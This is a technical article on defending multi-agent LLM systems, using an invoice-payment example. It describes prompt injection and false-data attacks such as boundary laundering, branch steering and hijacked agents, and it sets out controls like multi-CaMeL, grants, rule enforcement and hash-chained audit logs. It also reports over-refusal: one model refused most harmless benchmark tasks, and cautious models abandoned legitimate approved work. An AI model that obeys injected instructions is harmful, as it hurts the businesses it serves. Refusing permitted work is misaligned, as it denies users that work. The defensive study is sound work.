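| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with individual CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded against individual CaMeL, and all nine were cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted a web page into its request to the Slack Agent, which obeyed an instruction hidden in the page and sent a malicious link to someone else.

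*OMNI-LEAK* points out that at a rate of 0.2%, or about one in 500, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. The figure may understate the danger of individual CaMeL, because the attack goals came from a test designed for single agents. An attacker who knew that the agents pass text to one another could target the boundary between them, as the researchers did in their three-agent example.

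Multi-CaMeL's 0.0% attack success rate is good evidence, but failed attacks can't prove that the true rate is zero. The argument about the two channels matters more because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, provided the interpreter applies the first rule correctly. Unfinished tasks may also explain some of the fall in attack success. GPT-4.1 completed only a quarter of its tasks under multi-CaMeL, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the point where an attack could work.

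GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean it is immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model might succeed, as some did against every model in the Gray Swan competition. Because no attack succeeded, the benchmark can't show whether multi-CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 more secure, only that it lowered task success by 20.6 percentage points.

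### The cost in completed tasks

The researchers also measured how the defences affected task success on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete because the necessary data was missing, leaving 112. On average across the five models, individual CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

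The further loss from multi-CaMeL was small on average but varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, while Flash Lite and Fable 5 did slightly better than with individual CaMeL. On MultiAgentDojo the further loss was larger, at almost 9 points on average, and the five models' average success rate fell from 68% without CaMeL to 35% with multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest, which is fair for Fable 5 but hard to accept for GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But those two models are old, and stronger models generally lost less.

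Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. It possibly associated the well-known test environment with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Some tasks needed a step that nobody had planned. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned a close match, and the parent's program continued with the wrong data. Supplier Records could similarly return the details of a company with nearly the same name. A builder can reduce this risk by having the program check that the supplier number in the reply matches the one in the request.

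Even a completed task may be less useful than it appears. In the run that Peters-Gill and colleagues use to show multi-CaMeL succeeding at the website task, the orchestrator praised the first site's "clean design", but its planner had written that compliment before any agent opened the site.

The planner also needs to know each tool's output format in advance, because it writes the code that parses the output. The researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions in both benchmarks. Adding them is a small, one-time job for four agents with a handful of tools.

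### False data in a permitted field

The separation keeps agents from treating outside text as instructions, but the text can still contain false information. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes almost exactly the invoice company's problem. An agent saves an invoice's details on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The agent takes the right steps in the right order, but the account number belongs to an attacker.

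Multi-CaMeL allows this too. In the website task, the orchestrator took an email address from the first person's site and had the Slack Agent invite it to the company's workspace. The address was genuine, but anyone able to edit the page could have chosen who was invited.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against strong agent defences, while false data that passed for trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time. They conclude that splitting an agent into two models doesn't stop attacks that use false data. Tracking where data came from can stop them, but only with detailed rules about which values each tool may accept.

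Those rules also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. When Girrens and Wang made their system reject plans that used untrusted values in sensitive actions, it completed 29% of AgentDojo's tasks instead of 53%. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning on CaMeL's rules halved its success on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without such rules, so a company that also restricts account numbers will probably complete fewer tasks than their figures suggest.

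The loss is understandable, since many legitimate tasks depend on outside data. A supplier's new account number has to come from the supplier. The system must eventually trust that number, and the clerk's phone call is a good reason to. In Garby and colleagues' programming language, programmers must write an explicit command to raise a value's trust level, so a reviewer can find every place where this happens. The invoice system should likewise have one function that marks an account number as confirmed, and only the clerk's entry should be able to trigger it.

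The approval screen for a bank change should show the clerk the account number, its provenance tag, and the phone number already on file. It should leave out any explanation from the agent. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but explained the command with reasoning based on false data, which made it look justified.

False data can also influence a judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. The agent has to read a paper to score it, and the paper's text can raise the score even if the agent doesn't mistake it for a command. Similarly, if Orchestrator's program asks the quarantined model whether an email "looks genuine", the thief can influence the answer through the email's text.

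### Choosing between planned steps

Most programs contain branches, and untrusted data often determines which one runs. In the program above, the thief can trigger the second request by including a bank account in the email. This does little harm, because that request only records a proposal. But suppose the planner had written a branch that updates the account immediately if the email says the clerk has approved the change. The thief could then trigger the update with one false sentence, and control-flow integrity would still hold, since the step was in the plan.

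Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans need many branches to handle whatever appears there. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could send the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested 74 such attacks. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against a CaMeL-based agent and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary one, so the fixed plan gave almost no protection. The researchers then had the planner set limits for each branch, such as which websites the agent may contact and which values it may send, before the agent read any outside content. With these limits, none of the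 attacks succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the CaMeL-based agent's success on harmless tasks.

The limits don't check whether a branch's condition is true. When a request lacked an important value that only untrusted content could supply, the planner asked the user for it in 20 of 22 cases. The invoice company can apply the same principle by letting an email trigger only steps that would be safe even if the email were false.

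The tags themselves can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a value to "urgent", then changes it to "routine" unless an email asks for speed. If the email does ask for speed, the program skips that change, and the value keeps its trusted tag even though the email determined it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so a wrongly tagged value could end up in a message. The damage is probably limited, because the attacker could usually only choose between words the planner wrote. CaMeL also has a strict mode that aims to close this gap, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

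### Tasks that need instructions from outside

Sometimes a task depends on instructions in the outside text. A supplier might write that it now accepts invoice queries only through a new website, and explain how to register. The orchestrator's planner can't write a program for steps it hasn't seen, but if it reads the email, the protection is gone.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 tasks of this kind. CaMeL completed none of them with any of four older models, while GPT-4o without protection completed 53%. The test put CaMeL at a disadvantage because the researchers told agents never to ask the user for confirmation. But Li and colleagues also found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. MultiAgentDojo has the same 97 tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how well multi-CaMeL handles open-ended work.

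Newer designs give the planner limited information about what happens as its plan runs. In *Kaer* (2026), the planner can revise its plan when a step fails, but it receives failure reports only through a fixed set of templates, never in an agent's own words. The system completed 8 of 14 tasks. It can't recover when an agent reports success but missed some of the data, because only a failure triggers a new plan. *Trident* (2026) lets a quarantined model pass information to the planner by filling in fixed forms, and asks a person to approve some actions.

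Paying invoices is mostly routine, so the company can use fixed programs for ordinary cases and send the rest to an employee. If the employee decides that a supplier's new procedure is legitimate, they should describe it to Orchestrator in their own words, because pasting in the email would put the supplier's text into the instruction channel.

### Memory, queues and outside agents

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent and starts each job afresh. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that talk as equals, share a memory, pass messages through queues or call one another in loops. In such systems, it may be unclear who counts as an agent's user. Their general principle still applies: text should never become more trusted just because it has moved from one agent to another.

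Memory is the most likely problem for the invoice company. If Supplier Records keeps earlier conversations and its planner reads them, the planner can treat text from last month's email as an instruction. Girrens and Wang's system stores each result with its tag and shows later planners a description, such as "Acme invoice", instead of the contents. In tests that spread tasks over several requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time.

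An outside agent might not run the interpreter and could remove or falsify tags, so the orchestrator should treat everything the agent sends back as untrusted data. That would also have helped against agent session smuggling, where a research assistant's questions reached the model that could buy shares. Multi-CaMeL would have stored those questions as values that no planner read.

The two channels can't protect an agent from a hostile parent. An attacker who controls Orchestrator can write anything in the message, and Supplier Records will treat it as an instruction. An outsider who can forge a message from Orchestrator can do the same, so the channels still depend on signatures. The signature should cover the message, the variables and their tags. Otherwise, someone who intercepts them in transit could relabel a thief's account number as one the clerk had confirmed.

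## Limiting which messages and actions are allowed

Even with signatures and separate channels, an agent can receive a false value or fall under an attacker's control. To do damage, it has to send a message or call a tool. The company can route both through an enforcement point, which is ordinary code outside the model that blocks anything its rules don't allow. The model can't change those rules. If a planted email persuades Invoice Reader to write to Payments, the enforcement point blocks the message because no rule lets Invoice Reader contact Payments.

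Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measured how often models rely on this protection. Four models worked on tasks with a protected action, such as a payment, and received invalid proof that someone had authorised it. Llama 4 Maverick requested the action anyway in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. None of these requests succeeded, because code checked the proof before every action and rejected it if it was invalid. The researchers note that this result follows from the design. It holds only if the model has no other way to carry out the action.

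### Where the idea comes from

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor" for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The monitor checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough to test completely. A Honeywell system of the time did not meet these requirements because most of its operating system ran with the checks switched off and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. A language model with billions of parameters is also too large to test completely, which is a good reason to keep models out of the final decision on whether to allow an action.

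Least privilege is a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) quotes their wording: every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Invoice Reader only needs to read one inbox, so it shouldn't be able to reach the bank.

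Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the company lost its billing information. The compiler had permissions from both the company and the user but no way to specify which it was using.

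Payments has the same weakness if it accepts account numbers in messages, because the sender chooses the account and Payments uses its own bank access to make the transfer. Hardy's remedy is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. The ticket both identifies the object and gives permission to use it, so nobody can choose an object and rely on another party's permission. The invoice company can get much the same effect by letting requests name only a supplier and having code look up that supplier's confirmed account.

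### From a list of agents to a table of rules

A builder can draw up the rules in five steps:

1. List every agent and every tool, including what each tool can change and which program holds its password.
2. Draw the permitted message routes between agents.
3. Give each agent only the tools that its role needs.
4. For each task, issue grants that can only become narrower as agents pass them on.
5. Require a person to confirm actions that are costly to undo.

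Much of the second step may already be done. According to *MESA* (2026), developers who use common frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI declare the routes in a configuration before the system starts. Enforcing these routes can be simple. In *CypherMAS* (2026), a benchmark for routing between agents, the tool for sending messages returns an error if the recipient isn't on the sender's list.

The drawing should also include shared records. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) treats who may modify a record as a separate design choice from who may send messages. If Invoice Reader could write notes in the supplier database and Supplier Records could read them, the two agents would have a route between them that no message rule covers.

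Routing rules protect a system by blocking messages, and there is little evidence that sending a permitted message along a different route makes it safer. When Zhu and colleagues sent the same final message by different routes, none of 27 comparisons showed a large effect on what the models did. When agents could rewrite the message on the way, the effect depended on the model. In one setting, changing the route cut wrongly executed actions by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but raised them by 7 points for Llama.

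For the invoice system, the rules could look like this:

| Agent | May send messages to | May do | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice Reader | Orchestrator | Read the invoice inbox; report the supplier number, invoice number, amount, due date and any new account | Requests to change bank details |
| Orchestrator | The other three agents | Propose a change of account; request a payment by supplier and invoice number | Direct use of the supplier database or the bank |
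| Supplier Records | Orchestrator | Look up suppliers; record a proposed change | Use of a new account before a clerk has confirmed it by phone |
| Payments | Orchestrator | Pay up to £50,000 to the supplier's confirmed account, once per invoice | Requests that contain an account number; larger payments without a person's approval |

Invoice Reader can report that an email contains a new account number, but it can't ask anyone to use that number. Payments gets account numbers only from confirmed entries in Supplier Records, never from a message, and its payment function has no field for an account number.

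The code that enforces these rules only compares values, so its result doesn't depend on how a request is worded, and the rules therefore aren't content inspection. A rule can search text without judging it, for example to check that a recipient's address ends in the company's domain.

The values must arrive in separate fields. If a model has to find the amount in a paragraph, the code can only check the number the model found.

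### The four ways in

| Way in | What the rules do | What the attacker may still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message in Orchestrator's name | The signature check discards it. With a stolen key, the attacker could propose a new account but not put it into use. | With a stolen key, false proposals and payment requests |
| Altered or replayed message | A changed account number fails the signature check, and the clerk's approval covers only one exact number. A repeated payment request fails because the company has already paid that invoice. | Delays, if the attacker can stop messages |
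| Relayed injection in a supplier's email | The thief's account number becomes a proposal and stays out of use until the clerk has phoned the supplier. | A false amount, or a clerk who believes the email and skips the call |
| Hostile member: a hijacked Invoice Reader | It can't change an account, contact Payments or reach the bank. | Invented invoices, payable to real suppliers |

The damage an attacker can do depends on which agent they control. A hijacked Orchestrator could request payments for invoices that don't exist, but the money would go to suppliers' confirmed accounts. An attacker who is a supplier could still profit from this.

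A hijacked Payments agent that holds the bank password could contact the bank directly and ignore every rule in the table. The enforcement point should hold that password and the one for the supplier database instead. Progent, a rule system for agents, has a similar gap when it runs as a separate program between an agent and its tools, because it can't control tools built into the agent.

### Grants that only get narrower

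The table sets limits that cover every task, but a single task needs much less permission. To pay one invoice, Payments needs permission for only one payment to one supplier. The system can give Payments a grant, a checkable permission for a named agent to take a stated action within stated limits.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) sets out when one agent may pass part of its grant to another. The new grant must have the same purpose or a narrower one. It may not add any kind of data, operation or destination, and it must allow fewer further handovers. For operations and handovers, the conditions are:

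operations(new) ⊆ operations(old)

handovers(new) < handovers(old)

In the paper's example, an orchestrator is allowed to process confidential contracts and send results to the user or to internal systems. It can give a formatting agent permission to send results to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address to that permission, the system blocks the grant.

For supplier 417's invoice, Orchestrator might start with a grant to handle that supplier's payments up to £50,000 for one hour. It would give Payments a grant for one payment of £48,200 within ten minutes. Orchestrator must hold every permission it passes on, but it has no access to the bank, so it can authorise a payment but not make one. Invoice Reader's grant would cover only reading the email. If an attacker hijacked Invoice Reader and passed its grant to another agent, that agent could use it only to read the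 same email.

Code has to check the whole chain of grants. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the grant it passes on. The verifier follows the signatures back to the original issuer and checks at every step that nobody has revoked the grant. It repeats this each time instead of relying on an earlier result, so revoking Orchestrator's grant also disables every grant that came from it. The checks can be fast, taking about 0.22 milliseconds per handover in a test on A2A cited in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026).

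Developers who use OAuth have to add their own way of narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of agents acting for one another but doesn't calculate a narrower permission at each step. Developers also have little shared experience of doing this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review from September 2026, describes narrowing at each handover as an idea that a few early sources share, not yet a consensus.

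Narrow grants don't stop double spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that two agents can hold equally narrow grants when only one may use the remaining budget. Suppose Orchestrator gives two copies of Payments a grant for the same invoice. Each grant is valid, but the two copies pay the invoice twice, for a total of £96,400. The enforcement point therefore needs one central record and must reserve the invoice there before it contacts the bank.

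Systems that create new agents as they run are harder to control, because nobody can list the agents or map their routes in advance. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) reported in July that no suitable policy language existed for such systems. *AGENTCAP* partly addresses this with rules about types of agent, such as whether an orchestrator may delegate to a reader. The invoice company can avoid the problem by keeping its four roles fixed.

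### Progent: a model writes the rules

Writing rules by hand works for four agents that do the same job every day. A general assistant may get a different task each time, and rules broad enough to allow every task would stop few attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write new rules for each task.

The model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls that the task needs, with limits on their arguments. Code then checks every call and blocks any that the list doesn't allow. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the list. This is risky because the model may have read an attacker's text by then, so a second check decides which changes take effect.

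The check uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be true together. Let A(P) be all the tool calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) those that the proposed rules P′ allow. The change takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that allows even one new call needs approval, including a change that swaps one permission for another. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list from an email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed for that, and an approver accepts. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes permission to send email, the solver would flag the addition and the approver could refuse.

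With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5%, and having a person review the rules and every addition cut it to 0%.

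Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a system with a coordinator and six specialised agents. Using one set of rules for the whole system, it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that succeeded without it. Those rules covered tool calls, so a builder would still need separate rules for messages between agents.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them. It also warns that hostile text in a tool result could lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening, but that helps only if the approver then rejects the change. The solver can't detect whether the initial rules were too permissive.

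### SEAgent: people write rules about paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, whose rules depend on where information has been. SEAgent keeps a graph of every agent, tool and database that has taken part in a task. Each has labels, such as whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its actions are. A rule can then block an entire path, such as one from any untrusted agent to a sensitive tool through any number of other agents.

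SEAgent targets confused deputies. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a web search agent that contains a hidden instruction. The search agent can't open doors, so it asks the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. Without SEAgent, the smart-lock agent unlocks it. SEAgent finds a path from an untrusted agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the call. The researchers had no large benchmark for such attacks, so they demonstrate this defense with a case study and give no success rate.

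| | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A model, for each task; people can add permanent ones | People |
| Other work by a model | Proposes changes to the rules | Drafts the labels, which people then check |
| What decides on each action | Code | Code, which asks the user where a rule requires it |
| If no rule matches | Blocks | Allows |
| Attack success on AgentDojo, before and after | 39.9%, 1.0% | 39.1%, 0.0% |

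SEAgent allows any action that its rules don't cover, which is a weakness because a forgotten rule can let an attack through. Progent blocks such actions by default, so a forgotten rule stops some work instead. An invoice company that adopted SEAgent could add a final rule that blocks everything else.

SEAgent's 0.0% came from a rule that blocks any sensitive writing or executing action that follows from unfiltered outside information. Paying an emailed invoice is such an action, so the standard rule would probably stop every payment in the invoice system. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none that used one or two tools and about 5% of those that used three or more. Ji and colleagues left the rules out of the multi-agent usefulness test because the tools were only simulated, so their results don't show how much legitimate work between agents the rules would block.

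### When a permitted action rests on a false judgement

Suppose supplier 417 sends an invoice for £4,820, but text elsewhere in the email leads Invoice Reader to report £48,200, and Orchestrator requests that payment. The rules allow it because the supplier is real, the account is confirmed, the amount is below £50,000 and the invoice is unpaid. The company overpays by £43,380.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes such cases as a failure of judgment integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data and J(q, d) the agent's decision. Let δ be added text that shouldn't affect the right answer. Judgment integrity requires that, for every such δ:

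J(q, d with δ added) = J(q, d)

Here the added text changed the decision from £4,820 to £48,200. The paper rates Progent and CaMeL as giving no protection against this, because they control only which tool calls an agent makes, not how it reaches its conclusions. Separating instructions from data doesn't help either, because the agent has to read an invoice to judge it.

The company can avoid this problem by comparing the agent's conclusion with a fact from another source. When an employee orders goods, the purchasing system records the agreed price in a purchase order. If that price is £4,820, code can block a payment of £48,200 regardless of why the amounts differ. This check also works when a dishonest supplier writes £48,200 on the invoice, even though Invoice Reader has read the invoice correctly and judgment integrity is intact.

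The rule table must therefore also require the amount to match an open purchase order. No agent that reads invoices should be able to create or edit those orders. The check also stops most invented invoices from a hijacked Orchestrator, which can't create matching orders. It doesn't help with purchases that never had an order, such as an emergency repair, so a person should approve those.

Many judgements cannot be checked against such a record. If Orchestrator decides which of two suppliers made the better offer, flattering text in one offer could influence the choice, and every later step would still follow the rules. The company can limit how much depends on the decision or have an employee make it.

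### Rules that are too broad or out of date

An attacker can get around a limit of £50,000 per payment by requesting twenty payments of £49,000. To find such gaps, a reviewer can estimate how much an attacker could steal through each agent using only permitted actions. For the Payments agent, one fix is to add a daily limit per supplier, which requires the enforcement point to keep a running total of payments to each supplier.

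Rules also tend to grow. Hardy recalls that every new permission for opening files created security problems in previously safe programs, and every new restriction broke working ones. By the end, the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* predicts that hand-written rules for each tool will become impractical where users install large numbers of tools from outside developers. A company with four agents can maintain its rules by hand, but it should review the table whenever someone adds a tool or changes what one can do.

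Fixing a false alarm can let attacks through. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which began with a Wikipedia search and went on to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent these errors. But almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker's text there could then trigger the same actions. Asking the user to confirm these actions would be safer.

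### Approvals and blocked work

People who approve routine requests all day may stop reading them, much as Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore false alarms. Suppose the company pays 300 invoices a day and five suppliers change banks. If the clerk had to confirm every payment, the five changes would be easy to miss among 300 ordinary requests. Code can check the payments against purchase orders instead, which leaves the clerk time to call the five suppliers about the changes.

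In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. That rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many requests a person would see in a day. Li and colleagues found that few AgentDojo tasks require a change of plan, so open-ended work would probably need more approvals. In Shi and colleagues' main tests, the system accepted every request automatically, as a careless approver would, and attacks still succeeded only 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo. Progent also substantially reduced the success of an attack that adapted to users' mistakes.

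SEAgent offers users a button to always allow a pattern. This reduces the number of questions they must answer, but it can be dangerous because it creates a permanent exception for the path the information took. Genuine and fraudulent invoices take the same path through the invoice system, so an employee who clicks the button for one supplier could remove the check for every supplier. Any such exception should also be restricted by supplier and amount.

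For the largest payments, the company can require two approvals. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes grants that are valid only if several people approve them. Zhu and colleagues measure such a rule by the smallest number of approvers an attacker would have to compromise. That number is one for a single approver and two if any two of three must agree, but it holds only if the approvers have separate credentials and check the facts themselves. In a test with Llama, false claims succeeded every time the attacker controlled enough approvers and never otherwise.

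Extra approvals can also stop honest work because a cautious model may give up before it reaches the enforcement point. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 went ahead in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. A builder should therefore count how many legitimate tasks the agents finish, as well as how many the code blocks.

Some mismatches are innocent, since a supplier may add a delivery charge or send only half an order. The company could accept small differences, but a tolerance of 2% would let a dishonest supplier add £964 to every order of £48,200. A fixed allowance for delivery would be tighter. When code blocks a payment, an employee should review the invoice. The code should also give Orchestrator the reason, as Progent does for blocked calls, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

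## Keeping a log that shows where a harmful action came from

If a clerk confirms a thief's account without phoning the supplier, the payment will pass every rule in the invoice system. An audit log can help the company find the email behind the payment, cancel whatever else the email set off, and work out which check failed and who was responsible, but it won't stop that first payment.

### What to record

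Code outside the model should write an entry for every message, decision and action, including those it blocks. Each field helps an investigator with a different job:

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | Find everything else the same agent sent |
| Time | Put events in order and compare them with the bank's records |
| Task | Collect everything the system did about one invoice |
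| Digest of the body | Check that the stored copy of a message is the original |
| Digests of the messages and documents it drew on | Follow a bad value back to its source |
| Rule applied, with its version | Tell a faulty rule from a missing one |
| Decision | See whether code allowed or blocked the action, or who approved it |
| Resulting action | Learn what changed, such as a transfer with the bank's reference |

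Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar list for tool calls and add the version of the agent's code. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it differs between models and may contain private material. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one of their simulated incidents, a text search for the relevant rule check returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct, while a search by field returned just the correct entry.

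The digests of earlier messages and documents, often called parent links, make it much easier to trace a failure to its source. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) planted faults in 120 runs and traced each failure backward through the records. They found the exact step that caused the failure in 98.3% of runs with full records, 48.3% without parent links, 16.7% with only a log of tool calls, and 10.8% with OpenTelemetry, a widely used tracing format. They designed both the records and the faults, so an investigator of real incidents should expect a success rate below 98.3%.

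### Chaining the entries

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's digest in the calculation of the next:

dᵢ = H(entryᵢ, dᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the function that computes digests, and dᵢ is the digest stored with entry i. If someone changes entry 500, its digest changes and no longer matches the one that went into entry 501. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

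A hash chain alone cannot reveal a change to the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain alone revealed the tampering at every position except the last. An intruder can also change an old entry and recompute every digest after it, so that the chain still appears valid.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to make earlier log entries harder to forge, using a secret key that keeps changing. The machine uses the key to authenticate an entry, replaces the key with its own digest, and destroys the old one. Nobody can work backward from a digest, so an intruder who takes over at 3 p.m. can't forge entries from 2 p.m. A trusted machine that knows the first key can later recompute the others and check the log. Schneier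 and Kelsey point out that the scheme can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check because an auditor who wants to verify one old entry may have to process everything after it. A Merkle tree combines the digests in pairs instead:

1. Compute the digest of each entry.
2. Join neighbouring digests in pairs and compute the digest of each pair.
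3. Repeat until one digest, the root, is left.

Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H, and an auditor who knows the root wants to check C. The log supplies three digests: one for D, one for the pair AB, and one for the group EFGH. The auditor computes C's digest, combines it with D's to get CD, combines that with AB to get ABCD, and combines that with EFGH to get the root. If the result matches the known root, C was in the log in exactly that form.

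Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof, so a proof for a million entries needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, in a log of 80 million events, proving that one event was present could take 800 MB with a hash chain but took 3 KB with the paper's tree.

They also showed how to prove that a log has only grown. The log supplies a few digests from which an auditor can compute both yesterday's root and today's. If both match, today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, relies on almost the same tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) states that a proof of growth for a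 log of n entries needs at most one digest more than log₂ n rounded up, which is 21 digests, or 672 bytes, for a million entries. A website's owner can use the logs to find false certificates issued for the site, though the logs don't prevent anyone from issuing them.

### Giving the root to an outsider

Suppose an administrator at the invoice company is working with the thief. The administrator could build a new log that leaves out the fraudulent email, recompute the digests, and present a chain and tree with no errors. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

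The company should therefore regularly send the latest root to someone whom neither its agents nor its staff can overrule. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) suggested printing roots in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. They also suggested that a company chain its accounting records and send the final digest for each period to an outside service. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a verifier with an outside copy of the root always detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, but never did without that copy.

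They used a public blockchain and estimated that, with one root for every 100 entries, 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They recommend a blockchain mainly for organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral third party. The invoice company could use its external auditor or a commercial time-stamping service instead. If it connects an outside agent to verify bank accounts, the contract can name a service that both companies accept.

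An insider can still rewrite any entry logged since the last root was sent outside the organization. At 100,000 entries a day, sending a root after every 100 entries leaves a gap of about 86 seconds between roots. The recipient should raise an alarm if a root is late, because an insider could delay it to get more time to rewrite entries.

The recipient also has to check each new root against the previous one. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, and Crosby and Wallach assume at least one auditor whom nobody can corrupt. Tampering will go unnoticed if no one examines the log. A root can't restore lost text, so the company needs a copy of the log on a machine that its agents and their administrators can't change.

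### Tracing a wrong payment

Supplier 417 calls to ask why the company hasn't paid its invoice for £48,200. The log contains a payment for that amount, and these are the entries connected to it:

| Entry | What happened | Drew on |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | An email arrives in supplier 417's name with an invoice that shows a new bank account | – |
| 211 | Invoice Reader reports the new account to Orchestrator | 210 |
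| 212 | Orchestrator sends Supplier Records a proposed change | 211 |
| 213 | A clerk marks the new account as confirmed | 212 |
| 388 | An email arrives with an invoice for £48,200 | – |
| 389 | Invoice Reader reports the invoice to Orchestrator | 388 |
| 390 | Orchestrator requests the payment | 389 |
| 391 | Payments sends £48,200 to the account on file | 390, 213 |

The investigator starts at entry 391 and follows every parent link back to entries that have no parents. One branch leads through 390 and 389 to entry 388, an invoice that the supplier confirms it sent. The other leads through 213, 212 and 211 to entry 210, which the supplier has never seen. Entry 210 is a copy, with a different account number, of an invoice the company had already paid. Code had blocked a second payment but let the new account number through as a proposal.

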